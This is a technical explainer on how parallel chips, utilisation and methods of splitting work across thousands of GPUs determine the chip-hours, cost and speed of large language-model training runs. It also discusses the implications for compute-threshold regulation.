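# How parallel hardware affects the cost and spread of large AI training runs

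## Why AI training runs on parallel chips

A large language model is a program that predicts text using a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly having the program make predictions on existing text, measuring how far off they were, and shifting every parameter a little to reduce the error. A big training run can take more than 10^25 additions and multiplications. Most of them do not depend on one another, so developers carry out many at the same time, or in parallel, on thousands of chips designed for the purpose. How far the work can be divided determines how long a run takes, what it costs and who can carry one out. It also affects which models have legal duties attached to them, because some rules apply once a model's training passes a set number of operations.

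An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips, not the total work done. Throughput is the amount of work finished per second, while latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. A ferry that takes 600 passengers across a strait in an hour has much higher throughput than a speedboat that takes four across in ten minutes, but its latency is also much higher.

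### Graphics processors and ordinary processors

Engineers design a computer's main processor, the CPU, for low latency. It works through a chain of instructions, each of which may depend on the last, and much of the chip consists of control circuits and memory that keeps data nearby. The graphics processor, or GPU, was first built to draw three-dimensional scenes, which involves applying the same few steps to millions of pixels. A single pixel can take a long time as long as the whole picture is ready on time.

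NVIDIA's *Introduction* to CUDA, the system that opened the company's GPUs to general calculation in 2006, distinguishes CPUs from GPUs by how they run threads, or sequences of instructions. A CPU runs a few tens of threads at once, each as fast as possible. A GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly, but gets much more done in total. It has room for so many because its designers devote more of the chip's transistors to arithmetic and fewer to control, since one control circuit can direct many calculating units if they all perform the same step on different numbers. This design performs poorly on any job where each step has to wait for the one before.

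The H100, a chip for AI data centers, is fast because it has thousands of simple calculating units, each of modest speed. NVIDIA (2022) described the chip's main version as having 132 blocks of 128 units each, 16,896 in all. NVIDIA now lists 67×10^12 operations per second for these units on 32-bit numbers, or about 4 billion per second for each unit.

The H100 also has 528 Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small tables of numbers and add up the results. In NVIDIA's preliminary 2022 figures, the Tensor Cores reached 1,000×10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about eight times as many as the ordinary units at the same precision. The current product page lists 1,979×10^12, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when enough of the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the peak is 989×10^12, the value used in *Democratizing AI*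 (2025), a study of model training on supercomputers. Real runs fall well short of this peak, and the share of it used for operations the model needs is called utilisation.

### Why language models suit these chips

Tensor Cores are worth the space because training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them means combining every row of the first with every column of the second. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices produces a table with 100 million entries. None of these entries depends on another, so in principle a machine could compute them all at once. Each entry takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2×10^12 operations on only 200 million input numbers.

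Matrix multiplication has a very unusual ratio of arithmetic to data movement, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind. As the matrices get bigger, the arithmetic grows with the cube of their width but the data that the chip has to move grows only with the square, so large matrices make it easier to keep the calculating units busy. The textbook gives this as a large part of the reason people build models out of matrix multiplications, so the models fit the chips partly because researchers chose models that would. The models also fit chips other than GPUs. Another chapter, *How to Think About TPUs*, describes Google's own AI chip as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory.

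The transformer, the design behind most of today's leading language models, is the clearest example of such a choice. Its predecessors, recurrent networks, read a text in order and keep a running summary of it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network needs the summary from the previous word to compute the next one. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many chips a developer has.

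In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the running summary that recurrent networks keep. In their transformer, every position in the text draws directly on the other positions through a mechanism called attention, and a set of numbers added to each token (a word or piece of a word) records its place in the order. They found that the number of steps that must happen one after another grows with the length of the text in a recurrent layer but stays constant in an attention layer. Attention compares all pairs of positions, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the length. However, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that, for a large model, this arithmetic exceeds the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens.

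During training, a model can process all the tokens in a text at once while learning to predict each next token, because the whole text already exists. A mask hides later tokens from each position, so a single pass over a text of 8,000 tokens yields about 8,000 predictions in parallel. When a model writes new text, however, it must produce each token before it can start on the next. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, assumes in its cost model that memory traffic rather than arithmetic limits speed in this case.

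### What happens in one training update

Training is a series of updates to the model's parameters. For each update, the developer's software takes a set of tokens, called a batch, and goes through the following steps.

1. In the forward pass the batch moves through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of parameters and passes the result on. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and a comparison with the actual text gives the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were.
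2. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient. For every parameter, the gradient gives how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.
3. The optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The next batch then meets a slightly different model.

Nearly all the arithmetic in training happens in the forward and backward passes. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) explains that an ordinary layer needs one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient of its own parameters and one to carry the error to the previous layer. In a model with 30 billion parameters, such layers account for over 90% of all operations. Each token therefore requires about 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass (a multiplication and an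 addition) and 4 in the backward pass, for a total of about 6.

Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in a model's life, updates the model on ordinary text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts a task, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the model is updated based on the grades. Once the model is in use, it answers people's requests with its parameters fixed, so it runs only forward passes. Evaluation, in which developers or outside testers measure what the model can do, also involves no updates and can take place at any point. RL, use and most evaluation require the model to write text token by token, so what holds for pretraining may not hold for them.

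### An example run

All the worked calculations use one imaginary training run. It trains a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. The model has 100 billion parameters in 100 layers, and it trains on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which makes 1.25 million updates. At 6 operations per parameter per token, each update takes 9.6×10^18 operations and the whole run takes 1.2×10^25. That is about 520,000 times the 2.3×10^19 operations used to train the larger model of Vaswani and colleagues, which took three and a half days on eight GPUs.

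A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 960 years to complete the training run, even if the model could fit into its memory, which it could not. This is about 8.4 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. On 10,000 chips, the run would take 35 days, with an update to the model every 2.4 seconds, assuming that 10,000 chips work 10,000 times as fast as one.

### Amdahl's law

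Amdahl (1967) doubted that adding processors could keep making computers faster, observing that about 40% of the instructions in typical computing jobs went to data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential by nature. A machine built for one purpose might cut that share by half, but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Parallel processors could therefore speed up a job by at most five to seven times, however many were used.

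Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The law that now carries his name appears in its usual form in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here N is the number of processors and s is the share of the job, measured in time on one processor, that must run in sequence. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one chip and 1% of it is sequential. With 1,000 chips, the sequential part still takes an hour, while the other 99 hours shrink to about six minutes, so the job runs only 91 times as fast. Using 10,000 chips raises the speedup only to 99, and adding more chips can never raise it above 100.

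Someone who rents all 1,000 chips for the full 66 minutes pays for about 1,100 chip-hours, compared with 100 for a single chip. The job finishes 91 times sooner but costs 11 times as much.

The same arithmetic applies inside a chip. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured the training of a layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% went to steps with very little arithmetic, during which the chip mostly waits for data from memory. Because the law depends on shares of time rather than of operations, infinitely fast Tensor Cores would have made that layer at most 2.6 times faster. The measurement comes from older chips and a small model, and Ivanov and colleagues achieved a 1.3-fold speedup over general-purpose software by moving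 less data, partly by merging steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, treat such steps as negligible in large models, because software can often merge them with the matrix multiplications and because multiplication takes a growing share of the work as layers get wider. For a model the size of the example, that is probably the better approximation.

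Gustafson argued that people were misapplying Amdahl's law. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics problems with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for those shares, but they got between 1,016 and 1,021 by making the problems bigger along with the machine. Gustafson argued that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a larger problem in the same time, and that the serial part hardly grows.

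AI developers have behaved much as Gustafson described. They went from eight GPUs in 2017 to the tens of thousands that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report for leading models, and they used them to train far larger models. Gustafson's version therefore fits the question of how large a model a developer can train in three months, while Amdahl's fits the question of how quickly anyone can finish a run of fixed size, such as the example. The sequential part of that run is in the training computation itself, not in housekeeping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph identify two dependencies that remain in transformer training. Each batch needs the parameters as updated after the previous batch, and each layer needs the output of the layer before it. The example run therefore requires 1.25 million consecutive updates, each with a pass forward through 100 layers and another back through them.

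### From parallel work to regulation

A common line of reasoning leads from the hardware to conclusions about who can train a large model and who can keep watch over it:

1. Training is parallel work.
2. So parallel chips do it cheaply.
3. So many chips do it fast.
4. So many people can do it.
5. So a regulator who counts operations can tell who is doing it.

Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it holds, so this report tests each one separately. The Amdahl example showed that low cost and speed do not always go together. Speed also does not determine who can pay for a run, because the example run needs 8.4 million chip-hours even if every chip works perfectly in parallel.

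Regulating AI by counting training operations relies on compute being a rough proxy for what a model can do, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). It also relies on large runs taking place in single large data centers, as they historically have, because these are easy to detect and belong to a few owners. Counting therefore works best when few people can do the training. Kryś and colleagues worry about newer methods that let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging results far less often, in many cases by a factor of about 500. A developer could use these methods to split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because the new methods change where the chips can be but do not reduce the compute that training takes.

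## Turning a training run into chip-hours

The number of chip-hours a training run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the number one chip performs in an hour. A simple rule based on the size of the model and the amount of training text usually estimates the operations needed to within 10% or 20%. A chip's hourly output depends on what fraction of its peak speed it reaches in practice. Published figures for that fraction differ by a factor of two or three, so it accounts for most of the error in an estimate.

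### Six operations per parameter per token

The 2 operations of the forward pass and the 4 of the backward pass follow from the shapes of the matrices. In a layer whose parameters form a matrix with I rows and K columns, a batch of J tokens forms a second matrix, with one column of K numbers per token. Multiplying the two matrices takes I × J × K multiply-adds, one per parameter per token, and each multiply-add is two operations.

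Erdil and Schneider-Joseph write the two multiplications of the backward pass with the same three dimensions in a different order, so each takes exactly as many multiply-adds as the forward pass. The total for N parameters and D tokens is:

training compute = 6 × N × D

For the example run, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The optimizer's arithmetic adds little to this total, because it happens once per update and each update covers 16 million tokens.

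The rule counts only multiplications by parameters, but attention also multiplies tokens by other tokens, which involves no parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second term for this: 12 × layers × width × text length per token, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. This term can be large in a small model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies it to a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, and attention accounts for 22% of all operations.

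Wider models have less of this problem because their parameters grow with the square of the width, while attention grows only in proportion to it. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares 3.8×10^25 operations from the simple rule with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. How developers pack their texts also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, puts attention at about 2% of the operations in pretraining, where tokens could attend only to tokens in the same document. If the example model has a width of about 9,000, which is typical for its size, texts of 8,000 tokens would add as much as 15% to its count, or about half that if the software skips the pairs of tokens that the mask hides. The worked figures below leave this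 out, so they are slightly low.

The rule also omits recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, and these take up a lot of memory. When memory runs short, developers have the chip discard the values and calculate them again later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The extra operations are deliberately left out of the rule because they only repeat earlier work and don't train the model any further. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that recomputing every layer on four NVIDIA B300 chips lowered peak memory use by 25% and throughput by 21%.

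### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The other experts aren't used for that token, so N in the rule must count only the active parameters, as NVIDIA explains in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

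The difference can be very large. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the rule gives 3.3×10^24 operations. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the computation needed to train it at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters.

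The active share of parameters is larger than the share of experts in use, because attention and some other parts run for every token. In one model that Tao and colleagues tested, the router picked 4 of 128 experts, or 3%, but 5% of the parameters were active.

### Why a chip misses its peak speed

An H100 can perform about 10^15 multiply-adds per second on 8-bit numbers, each of which takes up one byte. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between its memory and its calculating units, is only 3.35×10^12 bytes per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the first figure by the second and get about 299. Unless the chip finds 299 multiply-adds to do for every byte it moves, its calculating units will stand idle while they wait for data. The amount of arithmetic per byte is the arithmetic intensity of a job. (Counted in operations, the H100's figure is about 598, because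 a multiply-add is two operations.)

A matrix multiplication meets this requirement only if the matrices are large enough. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² bytes at 8-bit precision, so the intensity is n/3 multiply-adds per byte. It reaches the required 299 when n is about 900. When n is 100, the intensity is only 33, and the chip can't exceed about 11% of its peak. When n is 10,000, the intensity is more than 3,000, and memory no longer limits the chip's speed.

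In a language model, one of the dimensions is the number of tokens the chip processes together. For a layer with 10,000 by 10,000 parameters, the same calculation shows that an H100 needs about 320 tokens at a time to reach its peak speed. With a single token, it must read all 100 million parameters to do 100 million multiply-adds, and it runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Roughly the same happens when a model writes text for one user, token by token.

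Small models use chips inefficiently, partly because their matrices are small. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports on a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached only 12% utilisation, yet it processed about 15 times as many tokens per second as the largest, with 6 billion. Tokens per second are therefore a poor guide to how well a developer is using the hardware. Utilisation was highest for the mid-sized models.

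Mixtures of experts have a similar weakness because the router divides the tokens among many experts, which makes each matrix multiplication smaller. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the remaining time goes to steps with little arithmetic and to communication between chips, since a token and its expert are often on different chips.

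Limits on electrical power can also slow a chip. When Tao and colleagues ran very large matrix multiplications on B300s for several seconds at a time, the chips hit their power limit. The median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell by 15%. One type of multiplication also took 39% less time when the parameters were all zeros than when they were random. The researchers suspect that zeros draw less power, but did not measure it. A speed test on matrices full of zeros therefore makes a chip look faster than it will be in training.

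### Lower precision

Training software can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller and the chip has less data to move. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. For the newer GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses a 16-bit peak of 2.5×10^15 operations per second, and *LatentMoE* (2026) gives 10×10^15 at 4 bits.

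Precision changes the speed of a training run but not the number of operations it requires. An 8-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just as a 16-bit one does, so the example run takes 1.2×10^25 operations at any precision.

Lower precision also does little about the memory limit. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the peak speed but also halves the bytes the chip has to move, so the break-even side on an H100 stays near its 16-bit value of 900. The GB200 moves 8×10^12 bytes per second, so its break-even side is about 940 at both 16 and 4 bits, assuming it stores results in the same short format.

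DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work on DeepSeek-V3, and Zhao and colleagues report that in trials on two smaller models the loss of accuracy compared with 16 bits was under 0.25%. But chips of the H100's generation drop some digits when they add up 8-bit products, and the scaling factors that keep such short numbers in range require extra data movement, so doubling a chip's peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic doesn't double the speed of training. Reflection trained Beam mostly at 16 bits, with 32 bits for the sensitive parts.

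### Measuring utilisation

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula for utilisation, which engineers call model FLOP utilisation or MFU:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations needed per token / peak operations per second

Model FLOPs utilisation is calculated from the model's design, the measured training time and the chip's data sheet. Monitoring software often reports a different measure, called "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time the chip is busy. It can stay high even when the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory.

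The 6-operations rule counts only the operations a model needs, so estimating chip-hours with it requires a utilisation figure counted the same way. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on 256 GB200s with full recomputation. Utilisation was 26% counting only the needed operations and 33% counting the repeated forward pass as well, in line with the 34% from the chips' own counters. Both figures are correct, but using 33% with the 6-operations rule would underestimate the run's chip-hours by about a fifth.

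### What real runs achieve

Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. People planning a training run usually assume 40%. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting language models to another design, justifies that figure with earlier measurements of 39% to 45% for dense models on H100s. At 40% utilisation, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 73 days on the 16,384 H100s that Meta used. A chip in that cluster failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by only 1%.

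DeepSeek-V3's utilisation can be worked out from its chip-hours. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. With 3.3×10^24 operations, the chips averaged about 33% of their peak 16-bit speed, or 17% of their peak 8-bit speed.

*BYOD* contains a test of the assumption of 40% utilisation. The standard calculation predicts 77,519 chip-hours for LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, but its developers reported 130,000, which implies 24% utilisation. *EngGPT2* (2026) likewise gives average utilisation of 21% and a peak of 31% for a model that took about 235,000 hours of pretraining on older A100 chips.

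Reflection's pretraining of Beam is the best documented large run of 2026. The model has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 GB300s, which combine B300 chips with ordinary processors. Utilisation was 21% while training ran steadily, but averaged 18% over all the steps because the system took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed after each of 103 restarts. Only 77% of the run's 21.9 days went into steps that ended up in the finished model. Crashes, lost progress and other uses of the cluster took up the rest.

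The run needed 3.3×10^24 operations by the 6-operations rule. At 40% of each chip's 16-bit peak of 2,250×10^12 operations per second, that would take about 1.0 million chip-hours. Reflection had the chips for 3.2 million chip-hours, so utilisation over the whole period was about 13%. Utilisation was probably this low partly because of inexperience, since Beam was the company's first open model. After a set of fixes, the productive share of time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

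Tao and colleagues ran mixture-of-experts models of many sizes on B300s and reached 31% to 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak. These were benchmarks, and they reported the best rate for each model. They also assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the load evenly. With a learned router, throughput was about 1% lower for the smallest model and 9% lower for the next size up. A planner could use their numbers as a guide to what good software can achieve on these chips, and treat Beam's as a warning about everything else that happens during a run.

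### The example run in chip-hours

The calculation for the example run on H100s goes as follows:

1. The run needs 1.2×10^25 operations.
2. One H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs 0.4 × 989×10^12 = 396×10^12 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.03×10^10 chip-seconds.
4. Dividing by 3,600 gives 8.4 million chip-hours, or 35 days on 10,000 chips.

For a B300, step 2 becomes 0.4 × 2,250×10^12 = 900×10^12, and the run takes 3.7 million chip-hours. The table shows how both results change with utilisation.

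| Utilisation | H100, chip-hours | H100, days on 10,000 chips | B300, chip-hours | B300, days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.5 million | 56 | 5.9 million | 25 |
| 40% | 8.4 million | 35 | 3.7 million | 15 |
| 50% | 6.7 million | 28 | 3.0 million | 12 |

Raising utilisation from 25% to 50% halves the chip-hours, nearly as large a saving as replacing H100s with B300s. Poor utilisation can also cancel a new chip's whole advantage. At the 13% utilisation that Reflection got over its entire run, the example model would take 11.4 million chip-hours on B300s, more than on H100s at 40%. This comparison is pessimistic because the example model is dense and should use the hardware better than a mixture of experts does. For a dense model on H100s, 40% is a reasonable figure while training is running, and a careful plan also allows for interruptions.

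### Common mistakes

Most errors in these estimates come from multiplying numbers that don't belong together:

- Using a peak that assumes sparsity. The H100's listed 16-bit figure of 1,979×10^12 would cut the estimate for the example run to 4.2 million chip-hours. The same number is also the chip's 8-bit peak without sparsity, which makes the error hard to spot. For the GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* starts from a figure for 72 chips, and has to divide by 72 and then by two.
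- Mixing precisions. Developers often state the utilisation of 8-bit or 4-bit runs as a share of the 16-bit peak, and for a 4-bit run the result can exceed 100%. Anyone who multiplies such a percentage by the GB200's 4-bit peak will overstate its speed fourfold.
- Confusing FLOP with FLOP/s. Published papers are careless about this. Zhao and colleagues give the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 in "GFLOPS/Token", although they mean an amount.
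- Counting all the parameters of a mixture of experts. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 6×10^25 operations, 18 times too many.
- Taking a multiply-add for one operation, which halves the count. Chip makers count it as two in their peak figures, and so does the 6-operations rule.
- Applying the utilisation of the best stretch to the whole run. For *EngGPT2*, the peak of 31% in place of the average of 21% would have hidden about a third of the pretraining hours.

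## Splitting a run over thousands of chips

The estimate of 35 days for the example run assumes that 10,000 chips can share the work without waiting for one another. A single H100 would need 960 years, and it lacks the memory for the model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 16 bytes per parameter for training at 16-bit precision: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a higher-precision copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimizer's records. At that rate, 100 billion parameters need at least 1.6 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this data alone would fill 20 of them, leaving no room for the intermediate values that the backward pass needs.

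### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the tokens in a batch. The copies compute different gradients, so once per update they add these together in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the optimizer changes the weights. Each gradient goes to the chip that adds it up, and the total comes back, so each copy receives about two numbers per parameter however many copies there are. Chips can send the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still working on the earlier ones, so a fairly slow network is enough.

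Storing everything in every copy of the model wastes memory, so developers often spread the optimizer's records over the copies, and sometimes the parameters too. When the parameters are spread out, each chip fetches the ones it is missing just before it uses them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that fetching parameters this way moves 1.5 times as much data as the ordinary gradient exchange. The chips also have to repeat the fetching for every microbatch, the portion of a batch that they process at once.

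Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across a group of chips. The chips all work on the same tokens, but each computes only part of each result. They have to combine these parts after every one or two matrix multiplications before they can start the next. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives this as the reason developers use the method only over very fast links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between neighbouring chips.

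Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers into stages. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. Each stage sends only its intermediate values to the next, and the corresponding gradients are sent back during the backward pass. The stages exchange little data this way, but they are idle some of the time.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different experts, and in every layer each token is sent to the chips holding its experts and the results are sent back. Each token's destination depends on the router's output, so the traffic is irregular. On Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips, Vooturi and colleagues found that the model ran faster when they sent every token to every chip in the group. This moved more data, but in a regular pattern that the communication software handled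 more efficiently.

### The cost in communication

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how many numbers all the chips together must receive for one update. In the table, N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers, d the width of the model, f the larger width inside each layer, and k the number of parts the method divides the work into.

| Method | What the chips send | When | Numbers received per update |
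|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 2 × N × (k − 1) |
| Tensor | Partial results for every token | After every one or two matrix multiplications | About 8 × b × L × √(d × f × k), for large k |
| Pipeline | Intermediate values for every token | At each boundary between stages | 2 × b × d × (k − 1) |
| Expert | Intermediate values for every token | In every layer | 2 × b × d × (L − 1) × (k − 1) / k |

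Data parallelism is the only method in which the amount of communication depends on the size of the model and not on the size of the batch. With expert parallelism, communication hardly grows with the number of parts. The formula assumes that each token goes to one expert, but in the large models that Fan and colleagues tested, each token goes to 6 to 10.

Suppose the example run uses 10,240 chips, with 8 slices per matrix, 16 stages and 80 copies of the model. If the model is 9,000 numbers wide and each number takes 2 bytes, every chip receives about 3 gigabytes per update for data parallelism, 0.8 for the pipeline and 80 for tensor parallelism. For a split as small as 8, the tensor cost is 4 × b × L × d × (k − 1). Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the tensor traffic would take 1.6 seconds and the gradients sent for data parallelism would take 0.06, compared with 2.4 seconds for all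 the arithmetic in an update. A model that computes attention and the rest of each layer one after the other needs about twice as much tensor traffic.

No single method works well across the whole cluster. With 10,240 copies of the model, each chip would have to receive about 400 gigabytes of gradients per update, which would take 8 seconds. A pipeline can't have more than 100 stages, because the model has only 100 layers. Cutting every matrix into 10,240 slices would leave pieces too small to keep a chip busy. Combining the methods works better because the splits multiply while their overheads only add up. Modest splits of 8, 16 and 80 together use all 10,240 chips.

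Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, for a large enough cluster, total traffic is lowest when developers increase all the splits together as they add chips. With 16 times as many chips, a developer would double the copies and the stages and quadruple the slices. This result assumes that all links are equally fast. In practice some are faster than others, so developers usually limit tensor parallelism to chips joined by fast links. The developers of Falcon-180B, an earlier large model, used 64 copies, 8 stages and 8 slices, for 4,096 chips in all.

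### Idle time in a pipeline

If a whole batch went through 16 stages in one piece, only one stage would ever be working, and the chips would be idle 94% of the time. Engineers therefore send it through as a series of microbatches. The last stage waits 15 steps for the first microbatch to arrive and then has one step of work for each microbatch. The backward pass is the same in reverse. With p stages and m microbatches:

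idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

For 16 stages and 64 microbatches this is 15/79, or 19%.

More microbatches would reduce the idle share, but the batch contains a limited number of texts. In the example run, each of the 80 copies gets 200,000 tokens per update, or 25 texts of 8,000 tokens. If every text is one microbatch, the idle share is 15/40, or 38%. To have 64 microbatches per copy, the run could use only about 31 copies, on some 4,000 chips. Adding chips without enlarging the batch therefore makes a pipeline less efficient. Developers can enlarge the batch, but at some point extra tokens do little to improve each update.

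An interleaved schedule gives each chip several short blocks of layers from different parts of the model. Each microbatch then passes through all the chips several times, and the last chip gets its first work sooner. With i blocks per chip, m in the formula becomes i × m. Four blocks per chip would cut the 19% to 15/271, or 5.5%, and the 38% to 13%. Pipeline traffic would increase about fourfold, but it was small to begin with.

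Zero-bubble schedules split up the backward pass. The previous stage needs only the error, so a stage can send that first and compute the gradient of its own parameters when it would otherwise be idle. With 16 stages, this needs at least 31 microbatches and about twice the memory of an interleaved schedule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible in a large cluster, but *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) calls it prohibitive for large models. These assessments probably differ because consumer chips have much less memory to spare.

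All these formulas assume equal stages. The example model's 100 layers don't divide evenly by 16, so four stages would have seven layers and twelve would have six. The pipeline would run only as fast as the seven-layer stages, about 11% slower than with equal stages. The last stage also has to calculate the model's output, so Meta removed one layer each from the first and last stages of its 405-billion-parameter model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

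In one pipeline that Fan and colleagues profiled, the formula predicted 4.5% idle time, but the first stage spent 29% of each update on transfers and waiting, mainly because the last stage had 20% more work than the average. Interleaving makes it harder to balance the stages, because short blocks leave fewer layers to move around. A schedule with less predicted idle time can also be slower if it leaves chips waiting for data, as *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) points out.

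### Fitting the splits to the network

Links inside a data center get slower with distance. In the NVIDIA cluster that Fan and colleagues used, each chip can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its group of 72, but only 100 with chips in other groups. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster spread over several buildings, where delays also grow with distance. A message to a nearby rack takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

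An engineer has to consider how much data each split moves and whether the next calculation has to wait for it. Tensor and expert traffic is heavy and holds up the next calculation, so it should go over the fastest links. Pipeline traffic is light enough for slower ones. Gradients can go over the slowest links because they are sent while other calculations run. Meta arranged Llama 3 this way, with 8 tensor slices inside each 8-chip server, 16 pipeline stages across servers, and the copies of the model furthest apart. In the later cluster, each copy takes up 8,192 chips in one building, and only gradients pass between buildings.

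The best number of slices also depends on how many tokens each chip has. Fan and colleagues derive a rule for the case where the chips fetch parameters as they need them:

best number of slices = √(1.2 × f / s × r)

Here, s is the number of tokens per chip and r is how many times faster the links inside a group are than those between groups. The example run on 10,000 chips has 1,600 tokens per chip. If f is 36,000 and r is 9, the rule gives about 16 slices. On 625 chips, with 16 times as many tokens each, it gives 4.

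Joining more chips with fast links can make a pipeline unnecessary. Spread over 64 chips, the example model's 1.6 terabytes take up 25 gigabytes per chip, and a GB300 has about 298 gigabytes of memory. Fan and colleagues train without a pipeline, keeping the traffic between experts inside a group of fast-linked chips and fetching expert parameters from other groups well before the chips need them. On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this was 27% to 31% faster than a tuned pipeline but took 29% to 48% more memory. In a separate test, the speed advantage fell from 26% to 16% as the batch grew eightfold, because larger batches keep a pipeline fuller.

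### Utilisation as clusters grow

Some tests keep the batch fixed and divide it among more chips, while others enlarge the batch along with the cluster. The last column gives each chip's speed on the larger cluster as a share of its speed on the smaller one.

| Test | Chips | Batch | Speed per chip kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 8,192 to 16,384 | Fixed | 93% |
| Fan and colleagues | 6,144 to 12,288 | Fixed | 92% |
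| Fan and colleagues | 4,096 to 12,288 | Grows with the cluster | 98% |
| Vooturi and colleagues | 384 to 12,288 | Grows with the cluster | About 90% |

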